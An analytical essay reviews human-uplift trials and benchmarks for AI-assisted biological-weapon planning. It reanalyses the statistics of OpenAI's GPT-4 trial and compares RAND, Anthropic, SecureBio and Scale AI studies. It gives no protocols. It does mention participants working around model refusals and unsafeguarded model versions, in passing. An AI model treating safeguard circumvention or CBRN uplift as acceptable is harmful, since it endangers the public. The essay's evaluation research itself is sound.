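No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure, and so had not needed the correction.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of AI companies, attacked this reasoning in his newsletter. He argues that the correction exists to stop researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting whichever one works, which OpenAI was not doing. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to a model makes people more accurate, and he says this needed only one test and no correction. He thinks OpenAI did the reverse of what dishonest researchers do and, probably by accident, made a real result look like a null one.

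*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) states the principle more precisely. Researchers need a correction if they will reject a joint hypothesis, such as "GPT-4 improves nothing", when any one of several tests is significant. They don't need one for a single test of a single hypothesis, however many other hypotheses they test in the same study. By this standard, the correction is right for asking whether GPT-4 improved anything on OpenAI's list but wrong for asking whether it improved overall accuracy, which is much closer to what a tripwire should track. Marcus is therefore right on the main point.

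Marcus's argument is weaker where he treats the choice of test as obvious. OpenAI could just as reasonably have picked completeness or the number of high scores, and it could have tested experts alone or everyone together. Choosing among these after seeing which one is significant brings back the original problem. Reanalysing the old data can't settle the matter, but the repeat study that Marcus himself asks for would. It would have more experts and a single preregistered test, meaning one that the researchers commit to before they collect any data.

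### How large the gain could have been

One test of total accuracy has a further advantage besides its easier threshold. Averaging a person's scores over five tasks removes some of the luck in each. If scores on a single task have standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they scatter around the average), and any two of a person's scores have correlation ρ, then the standard deviation of the five-task average is

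$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + 4\rho}{5}}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the noise in the average is about 0.66σ, so the same average gain is about 1.5 times as large relative to the noise as it would be on one task. The gain in total accuracy could therefore be significant even though no single task showed a significant gain.

OpenAI's footnote gives no p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large) and leaves unclear whether "this difference" refers to experts, students or both together. We can narrow this down a little, because with 25 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The students' gain of 0.25 points would meet that threshold only if their average scores had a standard deviation of about half a point or less, which is implausibly small on a ten-point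 scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would meet it if the standard deviation was below roughly 1.9 points, which is quite plausible.

Suppose the standard deviation was 1.8 points in both cohorts. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain would then run from about −0.1 to 1.9 points, and the students' from about −0.8 to 1.3. The experts' interval just includes zero because it allows for error in both directions, while OpenAI tested only for improvement. On this assumption, a modest gain for experts is likely but far from certain, and a gain as large as four points out of ten in either cohort is hard to reconcile with the data. The students could easily have gained nothing, or as much as the experts.

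These estimates are for written answers from one model. For security reasons, OpenAI ran GPT-4 without browsing or data-analysis tools, and acknowledges that such tools could have made the model considerably more useful.

### What 25 people per group can detect

OpenAI lists low statistical power among the study's limitations and says that it could detect only very large effects. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest effect that a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

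$$d = (z_{1-\alpha} + z_{0.80}) \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, α is the significance threshold, and each *z* is the corresponding point on the normal curve. With *n* = 25 and a 5% threshold, *d* is (1.64 + 0.84) × 0.283, or about 0.7. The table shows how correction changes *d*.

| Tests corrected for | Threshold for each test | Smallest effect with 80% power | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 |
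|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.70 | 55% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.90 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.97 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 9% |

Even if GPT-4 raised scores on a task by half a standard deviation, which is a substantial effect, a test that corrected for all 50 comparisons would miss the improvement about nine times in ten. So we would expect the lack of significant results on individual tasks whether or not GPT-4 gave people moderate help.

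Walsh also points out that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 50 people per group with a single test, and about 124 per group after correcting for 50 tests. Besides limiting cost, OpenAI wanted to expose as few people as possible to the information, because every participant learns something about creating biological threats and the company expected to repeat the trial with new people for later models. A single test chosen in advance would have made a real difference easier to detect without exposing anyone beyond the same 100 people.

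### Marcus's other calculations

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which it treated as a level of increased concern. Marcus points to the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He says this could mean experts with GPT-4 were four times more likely to succeed, and is shocked that neither OpenAI nor the press mentioned it.

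Five experts in total reached the threshold on this task. If GPT-4 made no difference, those five people would have scored well anyway, and only the random assignment decided which group they were in. The chance that at least four of them ended up in the GPT-4 group is

$$\frac{\binom{25}{4}\binom{25}{1} + \binom{25}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}} \approx 0.17$$

Under Fisher's exact test, a split at least this favourable to GPT-4 would happen by chance about one time in six. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with GPT-4 halving the rate of high scores or multiplying it many times over. Marcus also chose this task from the ten that OpenAI reported across the two cohorts, and comparisons picked because they are striking tend to overstate the effect. "Succeed" is also too strong a word for a score of 8, since only a 10 meant successful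 completion under the rubric.

Marcus's second calculation uses the fact that more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks. He compares this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%, and concludes that the result is significant even by that crude measure.

The comparison requires a different set of people for each task, but the same 50 experts did all five. If some people in the GPT-4 group happened to be more able or more careful, the group would have tended to do better on every task, with or without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about a similar mistake in trials with teams, where analysing team members as if they were independent overstates the precision of the results.

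The size of the error depends on how strongly the results on different tasks are correlated. If the differences between the groups on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all five favour GPT-4 by luck is 1 in 6. If the correlation is perfect, the chance is 1 in 2, the same as for a single task. The same problem affects a colleague's remark that Marcus quotes. The colleague expected a combined analysis to be "massively significant" because 9 of the 10 comparisons pointed the same way, but those comparisons came from only two separate sets of people.

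OpenAI ran an analysis that avoids this mistake. It gave each person one number, the count of tasks on which they reached the threshold, and compared the groups' totals. With the threshold at either 7 or 8, experts with GPT-4 did better by what OpenAI calls a moderately large amount, but the difference was not statistically significant. Marcus can fairly reply that thresholds discard information, since a threshold of 8 treats a 2 and a 7 as the same. Average accuracy uses all the scores, so it is the best evidence for a gain among experts.

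### False alarms and missed effects

Marcus also points out that failing to reject the hypothesis of no effect does not prove there is none. OpenAI agrees, and says that common statistical methods aim mainly to avoid false positives, whereas a tripwire that misses a dangerous model may do far more harm than one that goes off too early. Statisticians have raised this issue in other fields. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* gives the example of an airport metal detector, where missing a weapon is so serious that a stricter threshold for sounding the alarm can be counterproductive. It also reports that experts have no clear consensus on when to correct for multiple tests.

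A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before the trial we think it equally likely that a model has no effect and that it has an effect of half a standard deviation. Suppose also that missing the effect costs ten times as much as a false alarm. With 25 people per group, the expected cost, in units of one false alarm, is

$$0.5 \times 10 \times P(\text{miss}) + 0.5 \times P(\text{false alarm})$$

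This is about 2.3 at the usual 5% threshold, about 4.5 at the 0.1% threshold that comes from correcting for 50 tests, and about 1.0 at a looser threshold of 20%. Even if the two errors are equally bad, the 0.1% threshold does worse than the 5% one in a trial this small, because it removes a few false alarms but misses nearly every real effect.

Those figures for the harm of each error are invented, and the harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Running another trial does little harm, but withholding a useful model from millions of people may do more. A loose threshold also requires a short list of tests, because 50 independent tests at the 20% level would almost always produce at least one false alarm. These considerations favour having developers choose one or two tests in advance and judge them by a threshold that reflects the harm of each error.

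Developers would also have to decide what size of effect matters, which is harder. OpenAI says it doesn't know what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and its threshold of 8 was a judgement call. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, under which developers would state which results would rule a worrying capability in or out. This is at least as necessary for a trial as for a benchmark. Otherwise, readers can interpret a gain of 0.88 points as reassuring or alarming, depending on what they want to find.

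*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons planning. It calls an uplift "material" only if it is both statistically significant and of meaningful size. This is reasonable for a large study, but in a small one the requirement of statistical significance makes a reassuring verdict likely whatever the model can do.

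The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the same problem with an even smaller sample. It compared ten novices who used a new model, Beam, with ten who used an existing one, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant and that the sample was small, but concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not directly measure uplift over the internet.

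The low scores are informative, because a person who scores zero with a model has gained nothing that the test can detect. But when one person in ten scores above zero, the true rate could still be as high as about 39%. The data support a weaker conclusion, that most novices probably made no progress with either model under those conditions.

### What the written answers measured

OpenAI defined completeness as whether an answer included "all tacit information needed to complete key steps". This presumably means weak tacit knowledge, the kind that people could write down. So the complaint that uplift evaluations ignore tacit knowledge is wrong about this trial, which was designed to score one kind of it.

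The trial could not measure somatic or communal tacit knowledge, because participants handled no equipment and worked alone. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, say that later text-based trials by Anthropic and Meta also fail to capture somatic tacit knowledge. However, they suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of somatic skill. In their view, anyone who sees tacit knowledge in general as the barrier should still become more concerned when models do well on tests of its other forms.

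It is less clear whether the rise in completeness shows that GPT-4 supplied practical know-how, because people with the model wrote longer answers. OpenAI itself notes that somebody who searches the web may find a detail, consider it important and still not write it down, while a chatbot produces long answers by default. Part of the gain may therefore reflect what people wrote down rather than what they found or understood. The version of GPT-4 that the experts used was particularly wordy. In one example it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10. The experts' gain in completeness was also twice the students', as we would expect if length was part of the cause.

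Long answers could also have weakened the blinding. Graders did not know who had used GPT-4, but long, orderly lists may have given them a fairly good idea. OpenAI could have reduced both problems by capping the length of answers or by questioning participants afterwards about what they had written. Questioning would also have shown whether participants understood what they had taken from the model. Someone who copies a correct answer without understanding it gets the same score as someone who could act on it, but the difference would matter a great deal once an experiment started to go wrong.

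The short sessions are another limitation, since a real attacker could take months. More time would help people with only the internet catch up, but it would also let people with a model ask more and better questions, so it isn't obvious which way the limit biases the result. In a later trial that Scale AI describes, novices with models generally kept their advantage, and often increased it, as they spent longer on a task. If the same was true of GPT-4, the short sessions made its benefit look too small.

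Walsh doubts that OpenAI's result applies more widely because, he says, the trial used just one threat scenario. But according to OpenAI, each task concerned a different agent and process. Five tasks is still a small sample of what an attacker might need to know, and OpenAI acknowledges that the questions may not have captured every aspect of each stage.

### Why the experts' and students' gains are not comparable

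The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. This might suggest that GPT-4 helps people who already know a lot and does little for beginners, and Marcus reads the high scores in roughly this way. He says that non-experts are less of a worry, because few of them reached the threshold, but that experts really do seem to benefit.

But the two cohorts used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the standard version, which often refuses. It restricted the research version to vetted experts working under supervision at a secure site. OpenAI noticed that the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the standard version's safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. When GPT-4 was used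 to classify responses, the gap was smaller, with refusals or technical errors in 28 of the students' responses and 17 of the experts'.

About half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, though it had too few people in each category to be confident. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, and it warns against treating them as typical undergraduates.

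Any of these differences might have changed the size of the gain, so we can't determine from the trial how much of the gap comes from expertise. The two gains differ by 0.63 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as before, the standard error of that difference is about 0.72, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI also reports that on the magnification and formulation tasks, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. How impressive this is depends on how far behind the students started, and unusually well-educated students may not have been far behind.

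Random assignment still makes the comparison within each cohort fair. But the experts were offered a model without refusals and the students a model with them, so the student results are weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done for a student who got past the safeguards. Both comparisons estimate the effect of access to GPT-4, since some people in the GPT-4 groups never used it. The gain among those who did was probably somewhat larger than the averages suggest. OpenAI defends measuring access as realistic, because an attacker might also overlook a useful tool.

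OpenAI changed the design for its next model, randomly assigning both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o without refusals (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). With this design, researchers can separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise, which they could not do in the January trial.

### The claim about laboratory access

One lesson OpenAI drew from the trial supports the critics of written tests. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had realised, but noted that bioterrorism has historically been rare. It concluded that something else, such as access to a laboratory or expertise in microbiology and virology, is more likely to be the bottleneck.

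The trial contributed only one part of this argument, the observation about how easy the information was to find. The rest depends on the rarity of attacks, which can have several causes. Few people may want to commit one, the police may stop them early, or those who want to kill may choose simpler weapons. As with the Norwegian bomber, nobody knows how many people tried and failed, so the number of attacks can't measure how severe the technical barrier is.

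Elsewhere, OpenAI says more cautiously that physical development may be a sizable obstacle, especially for people with a student's level of experience, and that the trial did not test this.

The accuracy scores also give some reason to doubt that information was no obstacle. On every task except ideation, very few participants scored 9 or 10. Published instructions may have been easy to find, but hardly anyone turned them into a nearly complete answer in the time they spent, even with GPT-4. Some might have managed it with another week. The rest would have had difficulty working out a correct plan, even before any laboratory work.

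## Other trials that score written answers

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack better than the internet alone. The study took place at about the same time as OpenAI's, but its participants had seven weeks rather than an afternoon.

### RAND's red-team study

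Twelve teams of three played attackers in four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model, each a different one. RAND aimed to give every team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience, so most teams were not novices. Each team wrote one plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

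Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. RAND then combined the two kinds of score:

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{\text{biological feasibility} \times \text{operational feasibility}}$$

A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets a 3, while one that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets only 2.2. Penalising a plan with one weak half is sensible, because an attack needs both halves to work.

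Plans from teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan came close to 7, the lowest score that RAND called satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that the models of 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack. The reported scores support only the narrower conclusion that a gain of two or three points from having a model is very unlikely. They imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points for the effect, which is consistent with a gain of half a point. RAND says that the study could have detected a change of about one point, but on the same figures a true gain of that size would have reached significance only about half the time.

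The people on a team seemed to matter more than the model. RAND added two teams that had a model but little experience of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest of all 15 plans. A third added team, skilled at getting around models' refusals, got the highest score, 5.24. RAND credits this to the team's careful reading of academic papers. The panel also didn't discuss this team's plan, and discussion had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Three teams are too few to establish much, but the pattern suggests that a 2023 model was a poor substitute for understanding the literature.

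One of the models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, but teams lost time checking its answers. The study therefore estimates the value of models with safeguards in place, and we can't tell how much better the teams would have done without the refusals.

### Anthropic's trials of written plans

The results looked quite different by 2025, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a new trial in its system card (the technical report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric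 covering the key steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports the two model groups' scores as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control score. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the ratio was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

The figure of about 2.5 is a ratio of average marks, not the risk ratio, so it doesn't mean that people with Opus 4 were 2.5 times as likely to produce a workable plan. Every participant made critical failures, with or without Claude, so a plan could get most of the marks and still be unworkable. Also, when the control group scores 25%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 4, which is below the fivefold gain that Anthropic said would create significant additional risk.

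The groups were small, but the gain for Opus 4 is probably real. The card reports a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both averages but doesn't define it in the text. If the margin is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the 38-point gain runs from about 25 to 51 points. If it is a standard error, the interval just includes zero.

Deloitte's graders could judge whether a step was present and correct on paper, but not whether its author could carry it out or would notice it going wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

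Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's. It presents the trial as an important update to RAND's null result because models had improved so much since 2023. Models had improved, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had frustrated RAND's teams. In addition, Deloitte's rubric assessed key steps, while RAND's experts judged whether a whole plan would work. These changes could account for some of the apparent progress.

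Few other developers published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers, and its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic's later trials set different tasks. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a trial on creative biology, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, lists one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, average scores in the protocol trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68. People averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, no plan both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed.

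Opus 4.6 had a higher count than its predecessor, which suggests that either progress on this task is uneven or the trial is too noisy to rank similar models. More novice trials might settle this, but Anthropic now has less reason to run them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several models as a significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so its assessment now concentrates on expert researchers.

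### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The most detailed evidence about novices comes from a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. "In silico" means that all the work took place on a computer.

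The trial used eight task sets. Six were sets of questions, ranging from practical problems in virology and molecular biology to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The other two were a coding task and a long virology design problem. Time limits ran from 1.5 hours for many of the questions to 13 hours for the design problem.

Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English or film, answered the questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but it isn't random assignment, and ten people is a small sample however many questions they answer. For the coding and design tasks, the researchers randomly assigned 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, each to one condition.

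Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than the chance itself. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The gain is large by either measure, but people with models still got most answers wrong. Marking was strict on three of the question sets, where a participant had to select every correct statement and no others.

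Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical virology questions, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without models 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4% respectively. Experts scored higher than novices with models in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half, so the study can't show that a novice with a model would beat an expert given the same time.

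The long design problem was the exception among the eight task sets. Novices scored 53.4% on it with models and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and they suggest that this removed much of the models' advantage by turning the task from finding the right literature into interpreting it. If so, a good part of the uplift on written tasks may come from finding the right document, which fits Olvera's point that the instructions for most techniques are already public. But the evidence is thin, because only about 15 people attempted the problem and part of their instructions was missing.

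Safeguards seem to have hindered participants much less than at RAND. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of having trouble overcoming them. This figure comes from an automated analysis of what people wrote about their work, so it includes people who never mentioned safeguards. In the same analysis, about a quarter of participants with models mentioned a refusal at least once.

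### Why novices scored below the models they used

A novice in this study could have pasted each question into a leading model and copied the answer. On most task sets with available data, the best model alone scored higher than the novices did with its help.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
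| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Part of the gap comes from comparing participants with the best model, which the researchers could identify after seeing the scores. Participants had to guess which model to trust, and the most popular one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled only a third of their messages. The gap disappears where the comparison is with the average model, as in the human pathogen test.

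The rest probably reflects how people used the answers. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who knows little biology has few grounds for choosing between two confidently worded answers, and may reject the right one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and people may defer more on questions that are easy for models.

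On Humanity's Last Exam, novices working with language models scored higher than the best model alone, which seems to show that the novices contributed something of their own. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended questions. But some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which could also explain the lead, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early. The lead is also small, at about one right answer out of 18 questions.

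These results mean that a model's benchmark score can overstate how much it will help a novice. To benefit, a person has to ask a useful question and recognise a good answer. The study made asking easy by supplying complete, well-written questions. In the lab, a beginner must first notice which detail matters and describe it, so the gap between a model's score and the help its user gets is probably wider there.

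The gap could also shrink without anyone becoming more capable. Participants would have scored higher if they had copied every answer from the best model, but their scores would then not have measured their own ability. Participants were also overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without models. A confident mistake affects only one question on a written test, but it could waste weeks in a laboratory.

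### Comparing the trials

The table sets these results beside those of the GPT-4 trial.

| Trial | Models | Time allowed | Written result, without → with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two models from 2023, with safeguards | 80 hours per person | 3.52 → 3.30 out of 9 |
| OpenAI, experts only | GPT-4 without refusals | 5 hours | Accuracy up 0.88 out of 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (2025) without safeguards | 2 days | 25% → 63% |
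| Zhang and colleagues | Several models from 2025, with safeguards | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | About 5% → over 17% |

Better models probably explain much of the rise. Extra time doesn't explain it, since RAND allowed the most time and found no gain. But the four trials used different tasks, participants and marking schemes, so the last column doesn't show one measurement repeated over two years. Anthropic's results are the closest to a like-for-like series. The gain rose from 1.53 to 1.70 to 2.53 across three models, though each group had only 8 to 10 people.

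Even a perfectly comparable series would not show how fast laboratory ability was rising. Marks accumulate step by step, while one critical failure can sink a whole attempt. Suppose critical failures occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that a protocol with an average of *m* failures contains none is then

$$P(\text{no critical failures}) = e^{-m}$$

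The chance of a usable protocol is about 0.14% with the 6.6 failures reported for Opus 4.6, and about 1.4% with the 4.3 reported for Mythos Preview. That is a tenfold increase, but almost 99% of written protocols would still fail. In practice, failures probably cluster in the work of weaker participants, which would change these figures.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge, though they call it an urgent open question whether gains on digital tasks carry over to the wet lab. Their results are reasonable evidence about weak tacit knowledge, because several of their question sets cover practical problems that textbooks tend to leave out. They offer no evidence about somatic skill, the physical skill needed to carry out a protocol. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models from the same period completed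 the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much uplift is lost between written answers and laboratory work. But a threefold gain in written accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar gain in the laboratory.

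## Benchmarks that put practical know-how into written questions

Several of the question sets in the trial by Zhang and colleagues also serve as benchmarks, which developers give to a model without a human user. Benchmarks are the most common way to evaluate biological risk. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Early benchmarks mostly tested facts. Some later ones describe a failed experiment and require the model to identify what went wrong, because their makers wanted to test knowledge that people usually pick up in the laboratory.

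### Tests of stated knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used test of explicit knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), a paper on removing selected knowledge from models, uses a version with 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biosecurity.

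The benchmark is called a "proxy" because its questions stand in for truly dangerous ones, which would help attackers if published. The questions used cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. The question writers also wanted a test for "unlearning", which means training a model to lose hazardous knowledge while keeping the rest. Ho and Berg think this purpose may explain why many of the questions read like a science quiz.

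Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence. Scores are also an imperfect measure of uplift because, as they acknowledge, a low-skilled person could easily find some of the biology material online. A model that repeats this material saves the person time but adds little else.

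LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is more practical, covering tasks such as searching the literature, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a test of applied capability and WMDP as a test of knowledge. The part of LAB-Bench closest to laboratory work is ProtocolQA, which consists of questions about how to fix errors inserted into published protocols.

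By June 2025, according to Ho and Berg, both WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated: leading models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. But how quickly a test saturates depends a good deal on the format of its questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, reports results on 108 ProtocolQA questions that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to short answer. OpenAI also gave these questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of wet-lab experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. Every model OpenAI tested scored below 42%.

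*LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to FutureHouse's approach, uses longer and more complex protocols, and sometimes requires a model to find the error in the document itself. In June 2026, *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reported 63% on this test for its own system, 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the last two with access to tools. The system's developers ran these tests themselves, and newer models may do better, but the results show that models with near-maximum scores on the multiple-choice tests still had much room to improve at troubleshooting.

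Ho and Berg object that nobody knows how closely the inserted errors resemble real ones, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The second objection is fair if the error is in the written protocol. It matters less if the inserted error stands in for a mistake made in the lab, because someone can have the right protocol, do one step badly and not know which step it was.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

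*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio made to test knowledge that people find "not in textbooks but in lab meetings and hallway conversations". SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes a situation in an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web search and threw out the ones they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test leaves out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

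The web-search filter makes this benchmark a much better guide to uplift than WMDP. If non-experts couldn't find an answer online, a model that provides it is probably giving people something they couldn't get from the internet alone.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert.

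An average of 22% makes the experts look worse than they are. The usual form of the test has the same strict marking as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, so misjudging one statement in the list loses the mark. If somebody judges each of *n* statements correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting the mark is

$$P(\text{mark}) = p^n$$

With six statements, a score of 22% corresponds to judging about 78% of the statements correctly, and a score of 52% to about 90%. The leading models still make far fewer mistakes, but "more than twice the experts' score" exaggerates their advantage in knowledge. The test's format affects people's scores too. People averaged 40% on a separate set of 350 virology questions, which SecureBio supplied to OpenAI and OpenAI describes as multiple choice.

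Each answer key also records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it because their training text contains the views of the whole field. This is plausible, and would explain how a model can give the consensus answer when most individual virologists don't. On a few questions, SecureBio also found that models consistently gave a different answer from the key. As models improve, a larger share of the marks they lose may come from errors in the key.

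Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test and beat every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also beaten every expert earlier. SecureBio has since released a revised version of the test with 279 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results on the 107 questions that don't need an image for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%.

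Whether this test is saturated depends on what people use it for. Anthropic called it saturated in 2025 because models had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed because the best score was then 43.8% and faulty questions probably didn't account for the remaining marks. The leading models now all beat virologists at this kind of question, so the test is of little use for checking whether they do, but it is still useful for comparing models with each other.

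### The tests that OpenAI built

OpenAI made its own multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting with Gryphon Scientific, which wrote the tasks for the GPT-4 trial. According to OpenAI, the tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, who would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field to find an answer. The troubleshooting questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't tried the procedure. OpenAI has not published the questions, so models are unlikely to have memorised them.

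OpenAI's definition specifies who knows the answer but not whether that person could explain it, so it picks out weak tacit knowledge. Since the questions list possible answers, a model could also get some right by using general biology to choose the most plausible option, without having the insider's knowledge. This may make little difference to someone who needs the answer, provided the model can also reach it without the options.

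The expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. All the models OpenAI tested in August 2025 scored above 63%, but none beat the consensus. Pooling separate answers can produce most of the gap between the two expert scores, even without communal tacit knowledge. If nine people each had an independent 63% chance of answering correctly, a majority of them would be right 79% of the time.

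OpenAI built another set, TroubleshootingBench, from protocols that are not available online. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, and had to change several steps substantially if a protocol came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each of which adds a realistic mistake, describes the failed result and requires a short written answer. OpenAI then tested 12 other experts, and every model scored below their 80th-percentile score of 36.4%.

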